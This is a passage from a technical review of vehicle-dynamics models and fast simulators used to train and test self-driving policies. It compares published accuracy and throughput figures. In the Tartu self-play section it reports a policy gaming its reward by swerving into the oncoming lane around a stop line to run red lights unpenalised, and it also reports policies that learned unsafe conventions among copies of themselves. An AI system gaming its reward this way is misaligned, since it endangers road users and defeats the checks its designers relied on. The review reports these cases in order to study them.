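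When the outer wheels' share of the load reaches 100%, the inner wheels lift. The DynLimit car would need a lateral acceleration of about $1.45g$ to reach that point, far more than its tyres can supply, so it slides first. A loaded lorry with a centre of mass 2 metres high and a track of 2 metres would start to tip at $0.5g$. In the 50-metre bend it would tip at about 15.7 metres per second, although tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 wouldn't slide until 21 metres per second. A bicycle model has no width or height, so it can't represent this.

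Multibody models add the vehicle's separate moving parts. According to Mechanical Simulation's *CarSim Math Models*, a basic CarSim vehicle has 81 differential equations and 250 state variables. The model includes friction in the suspension springs, slight changes in wheel angle as the suspension moves, flex in the steering, and the short rolling distance over which tyre forces build up. The brake model can include anti-lock control and the effect of heat. CarMaker, from the German company IPG Automotive, is a similar, competing package.

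A basic CarSim model runs more than 15 times faster than real time on an ordinary computer. At 20 steps per simulated second, a billion steps would take one such computer about 39 days and 50 computers less than a day, not counting the computation for simulated sensors and traffic.

The measured data are harder to get. Mechanical Simulation's *Introduction to CarSim* (2021) lists suspension measurements and tyre forces among the data the model requires, and many of the model's tables accept results from test rigs. The company, which makes CarSim, claims that the simulation can then match physical tests as closely as repeated tests match each other. This depends on having data for the right vehicle and tyres.

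### The delay between command and movement

A car takes time to carry out a steering command. DynLimit gives its steering a time constant of 0.05 seconds, so the wheels complete about 63% of a small change in that time, while a car moving at 20 metres per second travels one metre. It also limits how quickly the wheels' steering angle can change, to 0.8 radians per second. Some systems also have dead time, a delay before the wheels start to respond.

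A policy trained in a simulator that doesn't model delay can learn to make sharp corrections at the last moment. On a real car, those corrections take effect late. The policy's attempts to correct the resulting error are also late, so the car may weave. Unlike tyre slip, this can happen at any speed.

### Measurements on road cars

*Kinematic and Dynamic Vehicle Models for Autonomous Driving Control Design* (Kong, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) compared kinematic and dynamic bicycle models with measurements from a Hyundai Azera, which averaged 13.8 metres per second on a winding test track. The researchers started each model from the car's measured state, gave it the recorded commands, and checked its predicted position against the car's. The two models were about equally accurate after 0.4 seconds. After 0.8 seconds, the average position error was 0.40 metres for the kinematic model and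 0.27 metres for the dynamic model, which used a linear tyre model.

The kinematic model's error fell to 0.33 metres when the researchers doubled its time step from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The longer step made the model turn slightly too wide. The real car also turned wide because its front tyres slipped, so the time-step error partly cancelled the error from leaving out tyre slip. An engineer who tuned the time step to match such data would get a model that is accurate only because these errors offset each other, and it could fail on another bend or another car.

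Kong and colleagues then used the kinematic model in a controller that steered the real car along a wavy path. The car's average distance from the path was 0.41 metres at 10 metres per second and 1.08 metres at 15. The path's geometry implies that peak sideways acceleration rose from about $0.16g$ to $0.36g$. The errors therefore became large below the acceleration threshold Polack and colleagues later recommended for dry roads, although sensor noise and the controller's short planning horizon may have contributed.

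Bou Ghosn and colleagues tested four dynamic models against an Audi A6 on city streets and a test track in Germany. The 28 drives totalled about 45 minutes, with sideways accelerations of up to about $1g$. The table gives the average error in sideways speed after one 0.02-second step. The Dugoff model is a tyre curve that is simpler than the Magic Formula and has fewer parameters.

| Model | Drives that stayed below 0.5 g | Drives that exceeded 0.5 g |
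|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, linear tyres | 0.020 m/s | 0.038 m/s |
| Bicycle, Dugoff tyres | 0.014 m/s | 0.024 m/s |
| Bicycle, Magic Formula tyres | 0.013 m/s | 0.019 m/s |
| Four wheels, Magic Formula tyres | 0.012 m/s | 0.018 m/s |

The tyre curve made much more difference than the number of wheels. With the same tyres, the four-wheel model was slightly worse than the bicycle model at predicting forward speed but better at predicting how fast the car turned.

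Bou Ghosn and colleagues put the boundary at $0.5g$ because errors jumped between a drive that peaked at 4.1 metres per second squared and one that peaked at 4.9. Earlier papers they cite restricted the linear-tyre bicycle to $0.4g$ or even $0.2g$, so the boundary depends on how much error the user can accept. Because the team reset each model to the measured state at every step, their results show where the models start to become inaccurate, but not how far a simulated car would drift from the real one over a whole manoeuvre.

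### Racing cars near the limit

Racing teams have the best published data on driving close to the limit of grip. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a lap that a driverless racing car completed at Monza in 2023, reaching 267 kilometres per hour and sideways accelerations of about $1.5g$. The researchers ran the same driving software and planned path on a multibody model and on simplified versions of it, and compared the car's largest distance from the planned path in each version with the real value. DynLimit cites the paper as evidence that simplified vehicle models change closed-loop results.

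The full model's average error was about 0.1 metres, and leaving out load transfer increased it to about 0.2 metres. Simplifying the tyres or merging the left and right wheels increased it to 0.3–0.4 metres, more than 40% of the real value. Nearly all the models put the car closer to its planned path than it really was, which could create false confidence in validation.

Sagmeister and colleagues also ran slower and faster versions of the lap. They had no real laps to compare these with, so they measured how far each simplified model departed from the full one. Most simplifications mattered less at lower accelerations, but the effect of leaving out actuator delay did not shrink. Close to the limit, reducing tyre grip by 10% changed the results over 18 times as much as any simplification of the model, so getting the friction right matters more than modelling the vehicle in detail.

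The comparison somewhat favours the full model because the researchers tuned it to recorded driving but did not retune the simplified versions. Retuning might have recovered some of their accuracy. The real data came from a single lap by a very stiff car whose controller was designed to tolerate errors in its vehicle model. The researchers expect similar trends in other vehicles and larger differences with less robust controllers, which could include a learned policy.

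*High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing* (Musiu, Iacovacci and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Monza study compared only the controller's distance from its path. Musiu and colleagues make a fuller comparison for their own simulator, which models a driverless racing car at the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi. They estimated the forces and slip on each tyre from the car's sensors and fitted the Magic Formula tyre model to the results, and their tyre model also changes with temperature. They fitted simple response models for the steering and brakes to track data and found that dead time was the most important part of these models.

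The simulated lap took 58.829 seconds and the real one 58.763. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because errors can cancel out over a lap. The typical error was 0.46 metres per second in speed and 0.14 metres (at most 0.60) in distance from the planned path. In the first corner the rear tyres slid in both the simulation and reality, but slightly earlier in the simulation, because the real turbocharged engine took longer to deliver its power.

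The simulator exposed a controller fault before it appeared on the real car, which was the most useful result for validation. The controller overestimated how much grip the tyres would lose when the car braked and turned at the same time, so it steered too early into three corners, first in simulation and then on the real car. Making the model this accurate took a lot of work, and it runs only about three times faster than real time. Increasing the time step from 1 to 1.2 milliseconds made the model oscillate at low speed.

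### Changing the vehicle model in CARLA

*R-CARLA* (Brunner, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) keeps CARLA's sensors but replaces its vehicle physics with an external program, as the CarSim link does. The program can be a set of equations, a Simulink model or a neural network.

One study compared simulated and real laps of a half-scale driverless go-kart. The simulated lap time differed from the real one by 5.48 seconds with CARLA's own dynamics, and by 1.03 seconds with a dynamic bicycle model and Magic Formula tyres. The difference in average distance from the planned path fell much less, from 0.21 metres to 0.18. CARLA's physics is meant for urban cars, so the result doesn't show that it would be as inaccurate for an ordinary car.

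The external program sends only a position on the ground and a heading, so the simulated camera doesn't dip when the car brakes or lean when it corners, even if the vehicle model computes those movements. If a policy steers from images, its input would lack these movements when the driving is hardest.

### Small changes near the limit

DynLimit shows how abruptly test results can change as a manoeuvre gets more demanding. It defines demand as the acceleration that the planned path requires, divided by $\mu g$, so a path with a demand of 1 would use all the available grip. The benchmark tested three controllers on eight kinds of task, such as bends, emergency stops and slaloms, at three friction settings and five levels of difficulty. The controllers passed 148 of the 360 runs.

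In the bend task, all three controllers passed at demands of 0.5 and 0.7, and all failed at 1.1 and 1.3. At 0.9 the result depended on the controller and the friction. In extra runs with a friction coefficient of 0.6, the Pure Pursuit controller passed at 0.85 and failed at 0.90, which correspond to 15.8 and 16.3 metres per second in a bend of 50-metre radius. The failed run left the permitted corridor by 0.09 millimetres. Almost any change to the tyre model could reverse such a result, so a pass or fail this close to the limit is weak evidence of how a real car would behave.

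Harder conditions did not always produce worse results. In one set of braking tests with different friction under the left and right wheels, two controllers passed when the friction difference was small, failed at a medium difference and passed again at larger ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a policy that passes an extreme test will pass every milder one.

Some failures had little to do with grip. On the high-friction surface, all three controllers missed the stop line at a demand of only 0.7, probably because they shared the same speed controller. In another test, a car hit an obstacle although none of its tyres had reached the friction limit.

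These results don't show where a real car would fail. DynLimit ran classical controllers, not learned policies, and gave them the friction value in advance. Its vehicle model is deliberately uncalibrated. The platform can connect to CarSim, but none of the reported runs used it, so nobody has checked whether the same runs would pass with a more detailed vehicle model.

### When a policy needs the detail

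A kinematic model with realistic actuator delay is usually enough for ordinary urban driving on a dry road. A car that takes a junction turn with a 10-metre radius at 5 metres per second has a sideways acceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. The model is reliable up to $0.5\mu g$, which is 4.4 metres per second squared with a friction coefficient of 0.9 and 2.9 with 0.6. With 0.3 the limit is 1.5, so the same turn on snow or ice is outside the model's reliable range.

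A straight emergency stop does not need a multibody model either, provided that the simulator limits braking to the available friction. From 15 metres per second, a car needs about 13 metres to stop with a friction coefficient of 0.9 and about 38 metres with 0.3. A wrong friction value matters far more here than a missing suspension model. Swerving or braking in a bend requires a tyre curve and a shared limit on braking and steering, and a policy that has to recover from skids must be trained in a simulator that can reproduce them.

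Heavy vehicles need more detailed models even in good weather, because they can tip before they slide and a trailer can swing out of line. Mechanical Simulation's *TruckSim Math Models* describes a sister package to CarSim that includes trailers and still runs more than ten times faster than real time. The measurements above all come from cars, racing cars and a go-kart, so they are weak evidence that any of these models is accurate for a lorry.

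Developers who train in a fast simulator can at least stop the policy from exploiting impossible grip. Polack and colleagues limit the steering angle according to speed:

$$\delta_{\max}(v) = \arctan\left(\left(\frac{l_f}{l_r}+1\right)\tan\left(\arcsin\frac{0.5\,\mu g\,l_r}{v^2}\right)\right)$$

For the Hyundai on a dry road, this limit allows a steering angle of about 28 degrees at 5 metres per second, 3.2 degrees at 15 and 0.8 degrees at 30. It adds almost no computing time, but it makes the car more cautious, and *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) warns that large safety margins make driving inefficient. A policy trained under this limit would also never learn the hard swerve that might avoid a collision. The formula also depends on the friction coefficient $\mu$, which a real car can't measure directly, so a limit set for dry asphalt gives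 no protection on an icy bend.

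## Training at scale in fast, simplified simulators

A simple vehicle model needs so little computation that one computer can simulate thousands of cars at once. The fastest simulators combine such models with lists of the positions of nearby objects instead of camera images, and they can produce decades of driving experience in an hour. Some researchers argue that the amount and variety of this experience make up for the missing detail. Their policies score very well in simulation, but some have also learned habits that would be dangerous among human drivers.

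### How batched simulators reach their speed

GPUDrive keeps hundreds or thousands of scenes in GPU memory at once. It stores quantities such as speed and heading in arrays that cover every road user in every scene, and the GPU applies the same bicycle-model formula to all the road users in parallel. The GPU also computes the observations and rewards, so the training code can use them without waiting for data from another part of the computer.

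Collision checks and maps could still slow the simulator down. Comparing every pair of 100 road users would take 4,950 checks per step, so Kazemkhani and colleagues group nearby objects into nested boxes and compare only those whose boxes overlap. The recorded maps have a point every 10 centimetres along each line. They also drop most of the points on straight stretches, which reduces the number of points by a factor of 10 to 15 and makes curves only slightly less accurate.

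In *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026), one policy controls all the vehicles, choosing each vehicle's action from that vehicle's own observation. PPO updates the policy whenever enough experience has built up. A scene with 32 vehicles therefore provides 32 training examples per step, and the computer has to store only one network.

Some newer simulators, including PufferDrive and TerraZero, move the vehicles on CPU cores and run the policy on the GPU. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how both processes share memory to avoid needless copying, and how 16-bit numbers halve the amount of observation data.

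GPUDrive's simplifications have side effects. The simulator has no map of lanes, so it is hard to reward a policy for staying in its lane. About 2% of the goals are unreachable because the recordings label some car park exits as solid road edges. The policies that Kazemkhani and colleagues trained are extremely aggressive about reaching their goals.

### Comparing throughput

Developers usually count agent steps, where one agent step moves one road user forward by one time step. A simulator that runs 1,000 scenes with 10 road users each, at 50 steps per second, produces 500,000 agent steps per second.

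The table combines figures from Wu and colleagues, who built TerraZero, with figures that other developers report for their own simulators. The second PufferDrive figure comes from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). Gigaflow is a simulator from Apple.

| Simulator | Throughput per second | What is counted | Hardware | Source of the figure |
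|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO, MetaDrive | No comparable figure | – | Ordinary processor | – |
| CARLA | Tens | Rendered frames | Not stated | TerraZero's developers |
| Waymax | 319,000 | Agent steps | One server GPU | Its own developers |
| GPUDrive | Over 1 million | Agent steps, simulation only | One consumer or server GPU | Its own developers |
| GPUDrive | About 8,300 | Steps during training | One consumer GPU | Its own developers |
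| GPUDrive | 11,000 / 22,000 | Agent steps | One consumer / one server GPU | TerraZero's developers |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 / 745,000 | Agent steps | One consumer / one server GPU | TerraZero's developers |
| PufferDrive | 390,000 | Steps | One RTX 5090 (consumer) | Its own developers |
| Gigaflow | 530,000 | Agent steps | Eight server GPUs | Its own developers |
| TerraZero | 560,000 / 1.3 million | Agent steps during training | One consumer / one server GPU | Its own developers |
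| TerraZero | 2.8 million | Agent steps during training | Eight server GPUs | Its own developers |

Many of these figures are not comparable. GPUDrive's developers report two figures that differ by a factor of about 120, because the lower one includes the time the policy takes to choose actions and learn from them. Wu and colleagues' measurements of GPUDrive are close to the lower figure. The million-step headline figure is therefore not useful for planning a training run. Wu and colleagues chose the setup for testing their competitors, so their ranking needs an independent check.

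CARLA's figure counts rendered camera frames, while the figures for Waymax, GPUDrive, PufferDrive, Gigaflow and TerraZero involve no camera images. SUMO's default time step is ten times as long as PufferDrive's, so even a careful count of SUMO's vehicle updates would not be directly comparable with PufferDrive's figure.

PufferDrive's speed advantage over Gigaflow depends on whether speed is measured in steps or in driving time. PufferDrive runs about 11 times as many steps per second on each GPU. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gigaflow simulates 42 years of driving per hour on eight GPUs, or about 46,000 seconds of driving per GPU every second. PufferDrive's 745,000 steps of 0.1 seconds each amount to 74,500 seconds, about 1.6 times as much. The two figures come from different hardware.

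### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in Gigaflow, using no human driving data. In a long simulated test, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives the distance as more than 3 million kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

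These figures imply an average speed of about 20 kilometres per hour. At that speed, the training distance is about 9,300 years of driving, which Gigaflow could simulate in a little over nine days on one eight-GPU machine. That is about 1,800 GPU-hours, or just over one GPU-hour per million kilometres.

The variety comes mostly from randomisation. Each simulated driver gets its own reward weights, so one may be penalised heavily for collisions while another is rewarded mainly for staying in the middle of its lane. The policy observes these weights and learns to drive in all these styles. Gigaflow also varies how strongly vehicles steer and accelerate, and it prevents some drivers from seeing others. The roads vary less. According to Wu and colleagues, all the maps are stretched or skewed versions of a few synthetic CARLA maps, and every kind of road user, from pedestrian to lorry, is simulated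 with the same bicycle model.

The policy then did well in three other simulators, although it had never encountered the benchmarks' traffic. On the reactive version of nuPlan's val14 test, where other cars respond to the ego vehicle, it scored 93.8 out of 100, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner. In Waymax, it collided in 0.43% of scenes, while the recorded human drives registered collisions in 0.61%. It also scored between 92 and 99 on three sets of CARLA routes.

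These results are weaker evidence of safe driving on a road. The recorded human drives score only 82 on the same nuPlan test, partly because a replayed car can't respond when the surrounding traffic behaves differently from the recording. A higher score therefore doesn't show that Gigaflow's policy drives better than people. In the CARLA tests, the policy also received exact positions and detailed map geometry, so those tests didn't include perception errors such as missing a pedestrian.

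Gigaflow's 17.5 years, or 3 million kilometres, between incidents is not directly comparable with human crash rates, because the other drivers in that test were copies of the same policy. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) puts the human rate at one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres in the United States, and as many as one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not test the policy on a real road, so its crash rate among human drivers is unknown.

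### An attempt to prepare a policy for Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They followed Gigaflow's general approach but trained in PufferDrive on a detailed map of the city, with 436 kilometres of lanes. Each episode put 32 vehicles, from bicycles to buses, in a square 200 metres across, along with parked vehicles and pedestrians who followed fixed paths.

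In early runs, the policies took sharp curves at impossible speeds. The researchers fixed this by giving each vehicle a random friction coefficient between 0.7 and 1.3 and making it run wide when a maneuver required more grip than was available. They also varied the strength of each vehicle's steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including this variation in the policy's inputs. These changes needed little computation, but without the variation in steering and acceleration, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where vehicles respond in a more complicated way.

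Two kinds of network each trained for eight to ten days on one GPU. In that time, the Deep Sets network went through 630 years of simulated driving and the Transformer went through 57. The two are almost the same size, but the Transformer needs far more computation per decision, so a faster simulator would have sped up its training very little.

The table gives overall scores out of 100. CARLA's score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

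| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA LAV routes | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes | 92 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The comparison puts the Tartu policies at a disadvantage, because Gigaflow's network is about ten times larger, was trained on versions of CARLA's own maps and had at least 15 times as much experience. But when the researchers watched recordings of the failures, they found that many had causes that more experience would not obviously remove.

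One cause of the red-light violations was a loophole in the reward. The simulator penalised vehicles for crossing a red stop line, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and run the light without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 violations the researchers checked. In the other 84%, the car had already crossed the line before the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction, but the training simulator did not.

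Stop signs caused a similar problem. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so the researchers didn't penalize driving past either. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62% happened when there was nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

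The most worrying result came from 63 tests in which the policy controlled two cars approaching a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other facing a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the tests the one on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome of only one test. The policy had learned to negotiate with copies of itself and apparently ignored who had priority, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

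It also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it usually passed behind them, but in 15% of cases it passed in front. The reward included nothing about pedestrians at crossings.

The policy turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests, without a specific reward for doing so. The Transformer's collision rates in CARLA were broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Sisask and colleagues nevertheless consider the policies unfit for real traffic. They plan to add missed objects and detection errors to the training, which has so far assumed perfect perception.

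### Adding a little human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to correct such habits with recorded human driving instead of extra rewards. They first trained a small network to imitate 200 recordings of nine seconds each, about 30 minutes in total. They then trained a policy by self-play and penalised it for differing from the imitator:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)\right]$$

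Training minimizes $\mathcal{L}$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO objective, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's action probabilities, $\pi$, differ from the imitator's, $\tau$, in the situations the policy encounters. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.075. The imitator drives poorly on its own, with a success rate of only 37% among replayed human traffic, but penalizing differences from it discourages unusual actions. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

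Training took 15 hours on one consumer GPU and covered 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The researchers tested the policy among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes. It caused a collision in 0.7% of them, compared with 2.1% for a policy trained by self-play alone and 1.6% for a version of SMART trained on the whole Waymo dataset.

Collisions were also milder with human data. Without it, 23% of at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injuries become much more likely. In the severity analysis of a policy trained with human data, 2% did. Self-play alone produces hurried driving because the discount factor makes arriving sooner worth more. An average episode took 38 steps without human data and 64 with it.

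The headline figures do not show that the policy with 30 minutes of human data left the road more often than self-play alone, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%. This offsets much of the reduction in collisions. The policy also scored lower than SMART on Waymo's realism measure, at 0.725 against 0.755, although it caused fewer collisions.

Variety in the training scenes made a bigger difference than human data. Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the training with between 10 and 50,000 scenes, each with its own map, starting positions and goals. With 30 minutes of human driving data, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14% to 0.7% as the number of scenes increased. Self-play alone also started at 14%, but the paper is inconsistent about its final rate, which is 0.5–1% in an appendix and 2.1% in the main results. The next table shows the rates in the 200 new scenes with the most interaction.

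| Training scenes | At-fault collisions, self-play alone | At-fault collisions, with 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the first 10,000 scenes. The researchers suspect that difficult encounters are too rare in nine-second recordings, in which case more such recordings would help little. Even the policy trained without human demonstrations took its starting positions and destinations from human data.

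Replayed drivers are also an imperfect substitute for people because they never react. Another weakness is that the vehicle model limits acceleration and braking but ignores the grip needed for turning. A car at 10 metres per second can change its heading by up to 30 degrees in a tenth of a second, which would require a sideways acceleration of more than five times gravity on a real road. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the policy without human data often swerved around the replayed cars. Some of those swerves may have been physically impossible.

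### From simple images to realistic ones

A policy trained on exact positions can't drive a car directly from its cameras. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few on-board sensors, if any, can supply the information that these simulators give their policies. One solution is for the simulator to render very simple images quickly.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that shows road users as boxes, lane lines as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. It runs at 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU. This is slower than PufferDrive, the simulator it is based on, but its renderer is about 1,000 times faster than HUGSIM's.

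In the first of three training stages, a small teacher policy learned by self-play from exact positions, over 25 billion steps. In the second, a much larger student policy drove every vehicle using the simple images. At each point, the program copied the scene and let the teacher drive on from there, and the student learned to predict the teacher's path. In a test with a smaller network, this method reached the same score as reinforcement learning from images in about 3,000 times fewer steps.

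Finally, the researchers paired real camera images with simple drawings of the same scenes. They froze the part of the student that plans the path and retrained the part that processes images until the real images produced nearly the same internal signals as the drawings. Gigapixel's policies therefore saw real images before the tests, although they never learned from a human driver's path.

The tests in HUGSIM used photorealistic scenes reconstructed from recorded drives. The best Gigapixel policy scored 38.5 out of 100, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. For a simpler version of the network, the scores were 33.2 and 20.7, respectively. The simpler version's score dropped to 18.5 when the researchers stopped matching the internal signals in the last training stage.

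In the hardest HUGSIM scenes, the Gigapixel policy scored lower than the imitator (21.6 against 32.5). Rowe and colleagues found that the imitator often drove fast enough to escape cars that were trying to hit it, whereas the Gigapixel policy yielded and got stuck. Across all scenes, the imitator collided at an average of 5.3 metres per second and the Gigapixel policy at 2.0. The Gigapixel policy's lower score may therefore reflect more cautious driving, but being easily trapped by aggressive drivers is also a problem.

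It isn't clear how much of the gain came from self-play. When the student controlled only one car during training, the simpler version scored 30.1, not far below 33.2. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, trains its student on real recorded images instead of simple ones, with a teacher's simulated drives as the target. The student scored 39.4 in HUGSIM, and 46.6 with additional rendered training scenes. The traffic around the teacher consisted of recordings and rule-based drivers, and self-play added little on nuPlan.

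Both approaches separate learning to drive from learning to see, so the driving policy can train without realistic images. The content of the images still limits what the policy can learn. Gigapixel has no debris, unusual obstacles, bad weather or glare, so training in it doesn't teach a policy to slow down for them.

### Can variety replace fidelity?

The strongest evidence that variety in training helps is that collisions fell as the number of training scenes rose from 10 to 10,000. Changing the steering and acceleration in the Tartu study also let the policy drive in CARLA without an accurate copy of CARLA's physics. In both cases, the policy encountered enough different conditions that it couldn't rely on any one of them.

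TerraZero takes this approach further. It uses recorded data only for road layouts and fills the roads with invented traffic, construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. It simulates lorries using a bicycle model with tyre forces, and its traffic lights can change in random patterns. The policy Wu and colleagues trained in it scored 94.2 on the reactive val14 test, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. But they adjusted the reward weights separately for each benchmark, so part of the score may come from tuning.

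They also report that a policy could drive on the left without specific instruction. The map contains the direction of each lane, which makes this result less surprising.

A policy can't learn a convention from varied training if the reward doesn't favour that convention. Suppose everyone on a side road goes first and everyone on the main road waits. If all drivers follow this rule, nobody crashes and everyone arrives, so the reward in self-play doesn't favour the real rule over its opposite. More training against copies of itself would make the policy better at its own convention, and collisions would begin only when it met drivers who had learned a different one. Chang and colleagues, who developed SPACER, call this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on roads.

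Adding other kinds of road users can reduce the problem. TerraZero mixes rule-based vehicles with the learned ones. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulator to train cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, with different movement and rewards for each. Its traffic scored 0.631 for realism on the 2023 version of Waymo's challenge, compared with 0.619 for Gigaflow. When all road users had the same movement and rewards, the score fell to 0.604. This supports variety among road users, but the gain is small, and the test doesn't measure how real people would respond.

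Policies trained against recordings do worse among copies of themselves. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies only among replayed drivers, the policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed traffic but 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies. Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play policy also depended on familiar traffic, scoring lower among IDM drivers than among copies. Self-play can teach more than driving among copies, since Gigaflow's policy did well in several kinds of traffic, but a low collision rate among copies is poor evidence of safety among people.

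PlusAI (2026), which makes driving software for lorries, trains its planner partly by self-play and uses a separate safety layer to check proposed paths for collisions before the lorry follows one. Such a layer can reject a path that would hit a parked car, but at a junction it also needs to predict whether the other driver will yield, which a policy trained among copies of itself may get wrong.

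## Experiments that move one policy between simulators

Some researchers train a policy in one simulator and then run it in another without further training, which shows how heavily the policy relies on the first simulator. If the two simulators differ in only one part, such as the vehicle model, that part must cause any lasting change in the results. A road trial can't separate causes this way, because the sensors, the vehicle and the other drivers all change at once.

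Agreement between two simulators doesn't show that either one matches real driving, partly because simulators share components. CARLA and SceneFactory, a newer simulator, both compute vehicle motion with the PhysX physics engine. If PhysX let cars brake too hard on wet roads, a policy could stop in time in both simulators but hit something on a real road. Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one simulator is wrong, though not which one.

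### From a bicycle model to a physics engine and back

*SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU-batched simulator that, unlike GPUDrive, simulates each car's chassis, suspension and wheel contact with the ground. A single setting replaces this vehicle model with a kinematic bicycle model without changing the roads, observations or rewards. The researchers trained one policy with each model, then tested both policies with both models, using 624 cars on 64 road layouts absent from training.

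A car that collides in these tests keeps driving, so it can still reach its goal. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it, and most of its entries are ranges because the published figures don't show how many of the cars that collided also reached their goals.

| Trained with | Tested with | Reached goal | Collided | Reached goal without colliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle model | Bicycle model | 100.0% | 3.4% | 96.6% |
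| Bicycle model | PhysX | 47.3% | 14.7% | 32.6–47.3% |
| PhysX | PhysX | 80.1% | 4.6% | 75.5–80.1% |
| PhysX | Bicycle model | 99.5% | 48.2% | 51.3–51.8% |

The policy trained on the bicycle model reached fewer than half of its goals under PhysX. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training without sideways slip or suspension movement.

In the other direction, from PhysX to the bicycle model, the policy had a 99.5% success rate, but the paper's abstract omits the collision rate. Nearly half of the cars hit another car, and only about 51% arrived without a collision, compared with at least 75% under PhysX. Training with the more detailed model therefore didn't produce a policy that could drive safely with the simpler one. The researchers think the policy had learned to steer harder to overcome forces that don't exist in the bicycle model.

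The cause may simply be a difference in steering limits. The paper gives a limit of 30 degrees for both cars, but an appendix gives a fitted limit of about 26 degrees for the PhysX car. If the appendix is right, the same steering command turns the bicycle-model car roughly 17% more sharply, even without tyre slip. Rescaling the command could fix that. The experiment shows that the vehicle model strongly affects these policies, but not how much of the effect comes from tyres and suspension.

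The results also come from one trained policy per vehicle model. A PhysX policy reached 80.1% of its goals with the original amount of training and 77.9% with twice as much, so more training of the same kind doesn't seem to close the gap to the bicycle model's 100%.

### SceneFactory's speed, friction test and calibration

SceneFactory runs 19,250 agent steps per second during training on one GPU, with 256 scenes of 16 cars each. An older program that used the same physics engine but handled the cars one at a time ran about 150 steps per second. At SceneFactory's speed, the 157 million steps that produced the 80.1% result take a little over two hours.

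PufferDrive is still much faster. Each SceneFactory step covers a thirtieth of a second, so the simulator produces about 640 seconds of simulated driving per second of real time, while PufferDrive's best result is equivalent to 74,500. Detailed physics doesn't explain most of this difference. In a test with 64 scenes, physics took about 54 of the 135 milliseconds per step, so removing it would have less than doubled SceneFactory's speed.

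The researchers also compared a policy trained only on dry roads with one trained on wet roads in 10% of its scenes and given information about the road surface. On a moderately wet road, the two reached 78.0% and 77.9% of their goals, respectively. The similarity is not surprising, because the friction coefficient was still 0.86.

The policy with wet-road training seemed to drive more gently. Zhu and colleagues measured the braking a car would need to avoid hitting another, $v_r^2/2d$, where $v_r$ is the closing speed and $d$ is the gap. On the wet road, the average of each car's highest value was 27.8 metres per second squared for the policy with wet-road training and 58.7 for the other.

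Both values are far beyond what any road car can do, and they depend heavily on very small gaps. Two cars 5 centimetres apart and closing at 2 metres per second give a value of 40. The policies also differed on dry roads (37.1 against 50.2), so the whole difference can't be due to wet-road training.

In simulated heavy rain, both policies reached only about 8% of their goals. The tyre model had predicted a complete loss of grip, and the simulator used a friction coefficient of 0.001, far below the 0.3 of packed snow. The result confirms that the friction setting affects the cars, but it is little evidence of how the policies would drive in real rain.

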